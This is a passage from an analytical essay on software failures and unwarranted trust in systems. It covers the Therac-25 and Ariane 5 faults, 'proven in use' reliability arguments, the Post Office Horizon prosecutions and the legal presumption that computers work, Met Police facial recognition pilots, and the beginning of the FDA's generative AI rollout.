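The Tyler fault is the only one that investigators traced to both machines. A different fault caused the sixth known overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. The program added one to a counter on each pass through a set-up loop and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and a patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April. The FDA then concluded that software alone could not be relied on for safety, and had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The final repairs included an independent check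 on the turntable, which the Hamilton clinic's consultant had recommended in 1985.

### Ariane 5's first flight

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and destroyed itself about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The European and French space agencies appointed an Inquiry Board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traces the loss to the software of the inertial reference system, which used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

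One part of the software aligned the system while the rocket stood on the launch pad. Its results had no use after liftoff, but on earlier Arianes engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without realigning the system, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The Board presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

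The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded this limit and the conversion produced an error.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the value against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

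The specification also required the computer to shut down after any such error, so that the other unit could take over. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because two units seldom break at the same moment, but it doesn't help with a design fault when both units run the same program on nearly the same data. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

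A ground test could have revealed the problem. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but the specification did not require this. The project had also planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

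The Board found that these choices reflected a general view that software should be considered correct "until it is shown to be at fault". It favoured the opposite view, that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best current methods can show it is correct. The burden of proof had shifted in the same direction on the eve of the Challenger launch, but there the engineers objected and managers had to argue with them. On Ariane 5, the assumption that the software was correct was part of the design and test plans for years without anyone having to defend it.

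### Masked faults and changed conditions

The good records of the Therac-20 and Ariane 4 misled the people who reused their software. The Therac-20's software failed repeatedly, but a safeguard masked the fault. Ariane 4's software did not fail as it later did on Ariane 5, because Ariane 4's trajectory kept the velocity value within its limit.

A hospital that had logged every blown fuse on the Therac-20 and looked for its cause could have found the Therac fault. No amount of logging on Ariane 4 would have found the Ariane 5 fault, and a hundred more successful flights would only have made the software look safer. To find it, engineers had to identify what the code assumed about the rocket and check those assumptions against the new rocket. The Board accordingly recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption its flight software made about the values it would receive.

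The distinction isn't entirely sharp. Ariane 4's low horizontal velocity protected its software much as an interlock would have, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Conditions also changed on the Therac-25 as its operators learned to type faster.

### When "proven in use" is a good argument

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they justify relying on it by its operating history. This reliance is often reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list reusing trusted designs, and making only small changes to them, among the known good practices for building dependable systems. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the faults left in an old program are mostly ones that rarely cause failures, while a new program still has both kinds. In data from some large systems, about a third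 of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and in some large systems another repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. The Ariane engineers who left working software alone were following respectable advice.

Leveson and Turner are less favourable to reuse. They call it naive to assume that extensive use makes software safer, since safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", and they think that rewriting it to get a clean, simple design may often be safer. Their argument is only half convincing for the Therac-25, because AECL produced very little documentation and apparently tested the software mainly as part of the whole machine, so a new program from the same company might have been no better. Keeping the hardware interlocks would have protected patients more reliably than either old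 or new code.

Littlewood and Strigini's defence of reuse holds only under conditions that neither Therac-25 nor Ariane 5 met. The old environment must resemble the new one, because a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. They knew of no way to measure how much two environments differ in the ways that affect a program, and so no way to convert a reliability figure from one to the other.

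Past successes are good evidence for a new product only if it resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure that resemblance. Even a perfect record on similar projects proves less than people expect. If n projects have all succeeded, and we began with no idea of the success rate, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Counting the Therac-6 and Therac-20 as two successes gives 3/4, so the Therac-25 would have a one in four chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula's assumptions are probably optimistic.

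A proven-in-use argument also needs enough running time. Suppose a program fails at an unknown constant rate λ per hour and has run for t₀ hours without failing. Someone who started with no particular belief about λ can represent their belief after the run by the density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates more strongly as t₀ grows. The probability of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all possible rates gives t₀/(t₀ + t), so the program has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. If AECL's 2,700 hours had been free of failures, the chance of a further 27,000 hours without one would have been about 9 per cent.

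For the most critical systems, the running time needed is impractically long. Some aircraft systems are required to have failure rates in line with a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure. To claim those odds, engineers who start with no knowledge of a system's reliability would need to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. They can claim more than the record supports only if they already had strong grounds for confidence. An engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and claims a 50% chance of a million hours without failure must have more or less believed that claim before testing.

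Computers have since made very long simulated tests much easier to run, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that confidence then depends more on whether the test equipment can be relied on to detect a wrong result. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter development practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on how dependable a system could be claimed to be because its makers had followed those practices.

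Another approach is to design the larger system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry in 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms, as the Therac-20 did. But that separation can be lost later. Looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

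## The Post Office's Horizon system: failure reports treated as user error

When money seemed to be missing, the people who ran Britain's post office branches often blamed the Horizon software and told the Post Office so, whereas staff in Chicago had not blamed the Therac-20's software for its blown fuses. The Post Office treated the branch reports as signs of carelessness or dishonesty and kept calling Horizon robust.

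The Post Office is a state-owned company, but self-employed operators called subpostmasters run most of its branches, often in village shops. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the computer company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold.

People with the authority to install Horizon approved it as a way of keeping accounts. Once it was installed, the Post Office also used its balances as proof. If a branch held less cash than Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded the difference from the operator, and it prosecuted hundreds of operators for offences such as theft and false accounting. A business can keep its books on a system that is occasionally wrong, because someone can correct the entry later, but to convict someone of theft, a criminal court has to be sure that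 the money existed and that the defendant took it.

English law lets private bodies prosecute, and the Post Office's own lawyers approved its cases, so Horizon is a less plain case of default conversion than the benefits office. But a lawyer who approved the prosecution of one operator was assuming that Horizon's balances were good enough to use as criminal evidence, not approving them for that use.

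### How Horizon kept its clean record

At the end of each accounting period, operators counted their cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. A theft, a miscounted bundle of notes or a software fault could produce the same shortfall. Operators who rang the helpline could not tell which had caused it, and many were told that nobody else had the problem.

The contract made operators responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office demanded payment for any shortfall the operator could not explain. Operators had to accept Horizon's figure to carry on trading, and some who could not pay declared cash they did not have. Paying looked like admitting a mistake, while making a false declaration was an offence and made the operator look like a thief.

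Pamela Stubbs, who ran a branch in Berkshire, disputed her shortfalls. Her MP was told to expect a full investigation, but neither of them ever saw a result. In *Post Office Group Litigation*, a High Court judgment on the operators' contracts, the judge found that the investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He did not accept that this was an investigation in any normal sense.

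Fujitsu knew of many faults in Horizon. Its support staff kept logs of known errors, with advice on handling each one, but operators could not read them. Some of the faults also looked like user error to anyone who heard only what the operator had done. *Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (Fraser, 2019) describes one that came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. An operator was moving £8,000 between branches, and when the screen did not clear, she pressed Enter repeatedly. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

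Operators noticed shortfalls down to the penny, but the probability of detecting a fault in Horizon stayed low because the Post Office had the power to decide what had caused a loss, and it nearly always blamed the operator. More reports did not weaken Horizon's record either, because the Post Office treated each one as another case of a careless or dishonest operator.

### Seema Misra's case

Seema Misra took over the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey in 2005, and her accounts showed shortfalls from the start. She rang the helpline and used her own money to cover the gaps. When she could no longer cover them, she signed accounts showing cash the branch did not have. In January 2008 the Post Office audited the branch, found a shortfall of more than £74,000 and suspended her.

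She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and a jury at Guildford Crown Court tried the theft charge in October 2010. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might have created the shortfall. Their expert could suggest how this might have happened, but he had seen only a limited part of Fujitsu's records and could not point to a fault that had affected her branch. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, which argued that Horizon had been tried and tested in thousands of branches over several years. The judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

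At Seema Misra's trial, the prosecution asked the jury to infer that Horizon was sound because thousands of branches used it without apparent problems. But some operators at those branches had paid for shortfalls they did not understand, so the record included an unknown number of system failures that had been attributed to operators. Misra's conviction then entered the same record as another shortfall blamed on the operator.

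In April 2021, after a civil court had examined Fujitsu's records, the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 other operators. The appeal court held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew, and that these failures were serious enough to make it unfair to bring any prosecution that depended on Horizon's data.

### What the civil court found, and what remains unknown

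Alan Bates led the 555 operators who brought the civil claim. The sixth judgment in the case, in December 2019, dealt with whether Horizon worked. Fraser found numerous bugs, errors and defects and concluded that the original version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The next version was better but still had significant faults. Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls on many occasions. Fujitsu's staff could also add or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the operator knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

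Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) were barristers for the operators. Their main lesson in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* was that a party needs a realistic case backed by careful expert and factual evidence. In this litigation, each side had a computer expert, and the experts worked through thousands of Fujitsu's logs. A single defendant in a Crown Court could hardly have assembled such evidence.

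More than 700 operators were wrongly convicted between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions that the courts had not yet considered. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 more operators, with support from the Post Office. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported that the department's reviews of those cases were still running late.

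None of these figures is a count of software errors. Fraser ruled on the system but not on what had caused each operator's shortfall, and the 2024 Act quashed convictions as a class, without a court examining each one. A few of the people it cleared may have stolen money. Nobody can say which, because the evidence against them came from Horizon, and its data could not be used to distinguish theft from the system's own faults.

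The government set up a public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams. In July 2025 the inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the harm to operators and their compensation. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) notes that some people were held liable for small sums, others went to prison, and some died before receiving compensation. The volumes on how the harm came about are still to come. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), Williams wrote on 8 July that he would publish all five together and that they were "some months away". He had begun sending warnings to the people he intends to criticise, who have a right to reply first.

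The first volume says that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. It is therefore hard to believe that the people at the top trusted its balances only because everyone else did. In August 2010, two months before Misra's trial, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and might then have to halt its prosecutions. A review could have given the Post Office an occasion to make the missing decision about whether to rely on Horizon, but Ismay gave the reliance that had already built up as a reason not to hold one.

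Most of the people involved knew much less than that. In *We apologise unreservedly*, a statement he made as the Post Office's chair, Railton said that the scandal was "not one event" and that many people had made choices over two decades. This fits what is known about the helpline staff, auditors and investigators who each handled one part of a case, though it is also convenient for a chair to say because it spreads the blame.

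### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made it easier to rely on the balances. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless the party using it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

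In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in a 1999 Act. Since 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), there has been a common law presumption that the computer was operating correctly. The presumption is rebuttable, so if a defendant can show that the software may not have been working, the party relying on it must prove that it was.

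This requires little of a defendant in principle, but the evidence is usually inside the system. An article in Computer Weekly by campaigners for reform points out that the burden therefore falls on the people least able to meet it. A defendant who wants the supplier's fault logs has to persuade a court that they are relevant, but without the logs may have little more than a suspicion to offer. Misra's lawyers had an expert and still could not get the evidence they needed.

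The barrister Paul Marshall, whose argument Solicitors Journal sets out, calls the 1997 advice a "colossal" error. He says it rested on two false beliefs: that the operator can see most computer errors, and that most of them come from what the operator typed in. The Post Office dealt with complaints on the basis of similar beliefs. Horizon's faults were often invisible at the counter, but the helpline and the law both treated an unexplained error as probably the user's, so an operator who suspected the system had nowhere to take that suspicion.

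Solicitors Journal also reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal when the Law Commission consulted on it, and suggests that the Post Office wanted to prosecute more easily. That may well be true, but the consultation came before the 1997 report, and so before Horizon reached the branches. The Post Office therefore cannot have been asking the Commission to excuse Horizon's faults.

### Would proof have been unworkable?

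A serious argument supports the presumption. Almost every prosecution now includes computer evidence, and if the prosecution had to prove that each computer was working properly, trials would take much longer and guilty people could escape on a technicality. The Ministry of Justice points out that section 69, if restored today, could cover every text message, email and social media post. Courts also deal with many driving offences using computer evidence that few defendants dispute.

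In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed a narrower reform in the House of Lords. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), her amendment would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The prosecution would have had to prove that a computer was reliable only where there was a real dispute about it, and most speeding cases would have gone on as before.

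The Ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records. This distinction is hard to draw. For example, the Ministry classed breathalyser readings as recorded, although a breathalyser calculates its result.

Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the operators since well before the judgment, had asked how other countries handle digital evidence. A minister wrote to him that France requires such evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot told the Lords that these countries' criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". This answers the claim that any stricter rule must be unworkable, but it does not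 show that stricter rules catch many faults, since a court can accept a certificate as uncritically as English courts accepted Horizon.

A presumption can also be true of computers in general but misleading about the cases that reach court. Suppose, hypothetically, that an accounting system is right 9,999 times in 10,000 and that 12,000 branches close their accounts every month. The system will produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 30 operators a year steal enough to leave a real shortfall, software errors will have caused about a third of the shortfalls that investigators see. Investigators look at branches where the system shows a loss, so errors make up a much larger share of their cases than of all accounts. The same reasoning holds for any system whose errors look like the offence.

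It is less clear that section 69 would have protected the operators. Courts had not applied it strictly. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective give evidence that a shop's computerised tills were working. Fujitsu's engineers were willing to testify that Horizon was working, and they would have seemed more authoritative than a store detective. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court. It accepts that a change could put more of the burden on whoever supplies the evidence.

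The cases from before Horizon support this doubt. Some branches had used a program called Capture. According to Parallel Parliament, the Labour peer Lord Beamish told the Lords that it ran on corrupted floppy disks and that "the program was wrong". He thought there were fewer than 30 such cases. The government has agreed to pay compensation, but in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. Capture came before Horizon, so most of these prosecutions must have taken place while section 69 was in force. If the convictions prove unsafe, the section did not prevent them.

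The operators most needed the fault logs and somebody able to read them. Requiring the prosecution to prove its system reliable would have helped if the proof had to include those logs, but probably not if an engineer's assurance was enough. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked the government how anyone could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it. She added that a presumption of reliability is even harder to defend when AI systems produce plausible falsehoods.

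### Reform by October 2026

The Ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and nearly a year later Lord Beamish thought the subject had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, and in March she offered the narrower version. She withdrew it after the minister promised to address the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but said this approach left in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when people know it often is not. He also wanted matching changes to the rules for civil courts, where the Post Office had pursued operators for money.

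In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write the criminal rules, considered a draft. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working, which was the argument for repeal in 1997. The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft covers compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, neither of which abolishes the presumption. One section deals with business records and the other with computer output that depends on information a person has supplied.

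The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee did not discuss computer evidence at its June meeting, where it signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026). Most of these rules came into force on 5 October, and they leave the existing part on hearsay evidence unchanged. Procedural rules may not be able to do what the campaigners want. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its agreement, in a discussion of expert witnesses, that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a question for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law. New rules could require prosecutors to give notice of computer evidence or hand over fault records earlier, which would have helped Misra a good deal, but the court would still start by presuming that the computer was right.

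## Police facial recognition and an FDA assistant: pilots that became normal use

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) introduced live facial recognition as a trial, whereas the Post Office put Horizon into its branches as a finished product. Between 2016 and 2019 officers set up the cameras ten times, at the Notting Hill Carnival, in shopping streets and once at the docks in Hull, and arrested some of the people the software picked out. In January 2020 the Met announced that it would use the technology operationally. Unlike the benefits office, the Met acted publicly and on the authority of its most senior officer, so any problem is more likely to be weak evidence for the decision than the lack of a decision.

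### From a face to a police stop

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. Officers compile a new list for each deployment. During the trials the lists ranged from 42 people, on Remembrance Sunday in 2017, to 2,401 in Romford in January 2019.

The software turns each face it finds in the video into a digital signature and scores how closely that signature resembles each one on the watchlist. The software flags a possible match only if the score exceeds a set threshold, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023). A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

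An alert shows an officer the two pictures side by side. The officer decides whether they show the same person and, if so, sends colleagues to stop that person and check their identity. Identity Week's *Met begins operational use of live facial recognition (LFR)* reproduced the Met's announcement, which called the alert simply a "prompt". The arrangement's safety therefore depends partly on how critically officers compare the pictures.

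### What the Essex researchers saw

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, studied the last six deployments, from Stratford in June 2018 to Romford in February 2019. They had access to the control rooms, the briefings and the teams on the street. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), they counted 42 alerts on which officers could have acted. Officers rejected 16 of these and tried to stop 26 people, but lost four of them, usually in a crowd. The match was correct for 8 of the 22 people they stopped.

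The press reported that the system was 81 per cent inaccurate, because only 8 of the 42 alerts were confirmed as correct. But the 34 alerts counted as wrong include 20 that nobody verified. If all 20 were right, 28 of the 42 would have been correct, so the true share of correct alerts lies between 19 and 67 per cent. It is probably nearer the lower figure, since officers looked at 16 of the 20 and thought they were mistakes. The 22 completed stops are firmer evidence, but the sample is small and is compatible with a long-run success rate of anywhere from about 20 to 57 per cent.

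The officers' check was a weaker safeguard than it appeared. Officers heard in briefings that a computer match alone did not establish anyone's identity, yet most of the people they chose to stop had been misidentified. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street team while still discussing the pictures, and the team tried to stop the person every time. At the second Romford deployment, officers with handheld devices often overruled a control-room decision to leave someone alone, but never a decision to stop someone. Fussey and Murray called this a "presumption to intervene".

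Staff assembled the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. Sometimes the software correctly flagged someone listed for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested the person for a lesser one that would probably not have put them on the list. The Met had justified the deployment as a response to serious crime, but it also led to arrests for lesser offences, a small instance of function creep.

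### A trial that was also a police operation

The Met said the trials would provide evidence for deciding whether facial recognition was an effective policing tool. It had a method for measuring how the equipment performed, but Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for judging whether the equipment helped the police. The Met also listed reducing crime and reassuring communities among the aims, but nobody appears to have measured whether communities were reassured.

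Because the pilots were both experiments and police operations, a person who declined to take part by avoiding the cameras could look suspicious to an officer. Officers stopped people for avoiding the cameras and arrested some for minor offences. At one site, avoiding the cameras meant an 18-minute detour.

The Met could have separated the two aims. Researchers in Berlin used a watchlist of volunteers, and evaluators in the United States tested systems on real crowds without sending police to stop anyone. The Met tried a volunteer-only test in April 2019, after its ten public deployments. Its evaluators reasonably complained that they learned little from it about police work, but a volunteer test could have supplied the basic error rates before the public deployments, as the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, had pointed out. The Met also changed the algorithm in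 2017 and the cameras after December 2018. These changes probably improved the system, but as a result the ten deployments tested several different systems.

Paul Wiles, then the government's Biometrics Commissioner, told MPs that police tended to think of a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". He thought a trial should end with a decision, based on the evidence, about whether to go further.

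In December 2018 the Met's lead for the technology said that a full evaluation would follow the ten trials, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police conducting final live facial recognition trials before full evaluation*. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that when the Essex report appeared the following July, the Met attacked its findings and called the pilot successful. An evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, concluded that the trials indicated the technology would make London safer. Computer Weekly later reported that the researchers Yeung and Li said this evaluation offered no concrete evidence for that conclusion.

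On 16 January 2020 the Met's Commissioner, Cressida Dick, told the Mayor that she intended to use live facial recognition and described the work done to meet the ethics panel's conditions, according to a note of the meeting (Mayor of London, 2020). The public announcement followed eight days later. In Computer Weekly's *Met Police to launch facial recognition operationally*, assistant commissioner Nick Ephgrave calls live facial recognition "a tried-and-tested technology". The first operational deployment, in Stratford on 11 February, led to no arrests (Dearden, 2020).

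This was a decision by the test set out at the start, because the Commissioner had authority over police tactics and approved this one. The trials showed that the equipment could find some wanted people in a crowd. They did not show whether it found more than the same officers would have found by other means, or whether those officers could recognise a false alert. Default conversion better describes the years before 2020, when officers were already stopping and arresting people while the Met called the work a trial.

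### The Court of Appeal on the South Wales pilot

In its own pilot, South Wales Police used facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). Edward Bridges challenged the force in court and won on three of his five grounds in August 2020, six months after the Met had begun operational use.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had interfered with the right to private life without an adequate basis in law, because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found that the force had failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of processing personal information. The force had also breached its duty to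 consider the effect of its policies on equality by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges did not rule out police use of the technology, and they rejected Bridges's argument that its use on him had been disproportionate. But their reasons show that after two years of pilot deployments, the force still had not adequately settled who should be on the list, where the cameras should go, or whether the software treated people equally.

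The Met also got some of these answers late. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested how accurate the Met's system was and whether it worked equally well for different demographic groups, with money the Home Office, the interior ministry, had awarded in August 2021. The algorithm had a setting at which differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Ideally, this kind of external validation would come before operational use, but it came three years after that use began.

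### Why the police and their critics give different error rates

The Laboratory found that at a threshold of 0.6 the software recognised 89 per cent of the people on a watchlist who passed the camera, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. The software wrongly flagged 0.017 per cent of everyone else, or about 1 person in 6,000.

The police prefer to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Campaigners divide them by the number of alerts. The results can be far apart because nearly everyone who passes a camera is not on the watchlist. If N people pass, W of them on the list, and the software recognises a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alerts that are wrong is

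f(N − W) / [f(N − W) + tW].

Suppose 100,000 people pass and 10 of them are on the watchlist. At the Laboratory's rates, the software recognises about 9 of the 10 and raises about 17 false alerts. About two-thirds of its alerts are therefore wrong, even though it wrongly flags fewer than 2 people in every 10,000. If 100 of the 100,000 were on the watchlist, only about one alert in six would be wrong at the same setting.

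False alerts can legitimately be measured as a share of faces scanned, which shows how likely the camera is to pick out a shopper by mistake, or as a share of all alerts, which shows how far an officer can trust one. In South Wales, 2,825 of 3,140 alerts were false, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against facial recognition. That is about 90 per cent of alerts, but a very small share of the faces scanned.

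The Met's recent false-alert rate is low, both as a share of faces scanned and as a share of all alerts. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, a rate of about 0.0003 per cent, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. It made 962 arrests following deployments in the same period. If each arrest came from a separate correct alert, at most about 1 per cent of alerts were false, whereas 14 of the 22 stops that the Essex researchers could verify followed false matches. Officers spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four. Eight of the ten were black, which is a reason to keep checking for bias, although ten is too few to measure it.

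At the Laboratory's rate, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts instead of ten. A stricter threshold, a better algorithm or a narrower way of counting could each explain the gap, and the total alone does not show which. Neither measure counts people on the watchlist who walk past undetected. The Met tested for these misses in its trials by putting some of its staff on a second watchlist and checking whether the cameras recognised them.

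### Croydon's lampposts

In October 2025 the Met began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with 15 facial recognition cameras fixed to street furniture. Earlier deployments had usually needed a van. Officers monitored the cameras remotely and switched them on only when colleagues were there to respond. In January 2026, a week before a court hearing on its use of facial recognition, the Met announced 103 arrests and a 12 per cent fall in local crime. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reported that the pilot would be evaluated in the coming months and that the Met had no plans to expand to other sites.

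The pilot ended in March after 24 deployments. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* quotes Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's lead for the technology, as saying the Croydon cameras would continue as part of its "regular" deployments. By June, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the Met was planning fixed cameras in the West End and Soho before the end of the year. Within six months, the Met had gone from having no plans to expand to choosing the next sites.

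The evidence of benefit is substantial. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, and officers made 173 arrests, with one false alert. Those arrested included a man wanted over a rape and a woman who had missed a court date in 2004. Ordinary policing had failed to find her for over twenty years, so it seems unlikely that officers would have caught her soon without the cameras. By autumn 2025, police across London had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 people arrested through facial recognition, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*.

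The claim about crime is weaker. According to Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*, the Met said that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot, and violence against women and girls by 21 per cent. LBC's *'Incredible' pilot of fixed facial recognition cameras leads to arrest of woman* gives an average of one arrest every 35 minutes. At that rate, 173 arrests would take about 100 hours, so the cameras were on for little more than 2 per cent of the six months. They could still have reduced crime by removing a few prolific offenders or by deterring people who did not know when the cameras were on. But the Met had chosen Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and an unusually high rate often falls without any intervention.

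Big Brother Watch also objects that the figures leave out the officer hours behind each arrest. This limited objection seems right. One cannot tell whether an arrest every 35 minutes is efficient compared with other police work without knowing how many officers were waiting near the cameras.

### Regulation after the expansion

Legislation has lagged behind police use of facial recognition. In 2019 the Met itself said that there was "currently no specific legal framework" for the technology, according to the Mayor of London's *Independent panel delivers report*. In November 2025 several more forces, including Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire, received vans with facial recognition cameras. Ng's *Live facial recognition pilot leads to 100 arrests in first few months* reports that ministers opened a ten-week consultation in December on how to regulate the technology. They proposed a regulator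 to oversee police use of facial recognition and similar tools.

In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, urged Londoners to tell the consultation that they did not want the technology on their streets. Garbett noted that politicians and campaigners had been raising concerns since the first trials. In 2025, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the statutory equality watchdog, called the Metropolitan Police's policy unlawful, but the force denied this.

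In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's use of facial recognition. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom the cameras had wrongly matched near London Bridge station. They said they would appeal. In June Big Brother Watch was still asking the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament had legislated. By then the police had been using it for almost ten years without an Act that specifically authorised it.

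### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold, moved generative AI from pilot to general use in weeks. On 8 May 2025 it announced that some of its scientific reviewers had completed a successful pilot of the software, which writes text in response to instructions. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, told every centre in the agency to have the tool running by 30 June.

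The announcement offered enthusiasm as evidence, including one reviewer's statement that tasks that had taken three days now took minutes. It did not report how many reviewers had taken part, how often the software was wrong or how long reviewers spent checking its work. Without the checking time, the time saved is evidence only about speed, like the benefits office's shorter backlog.

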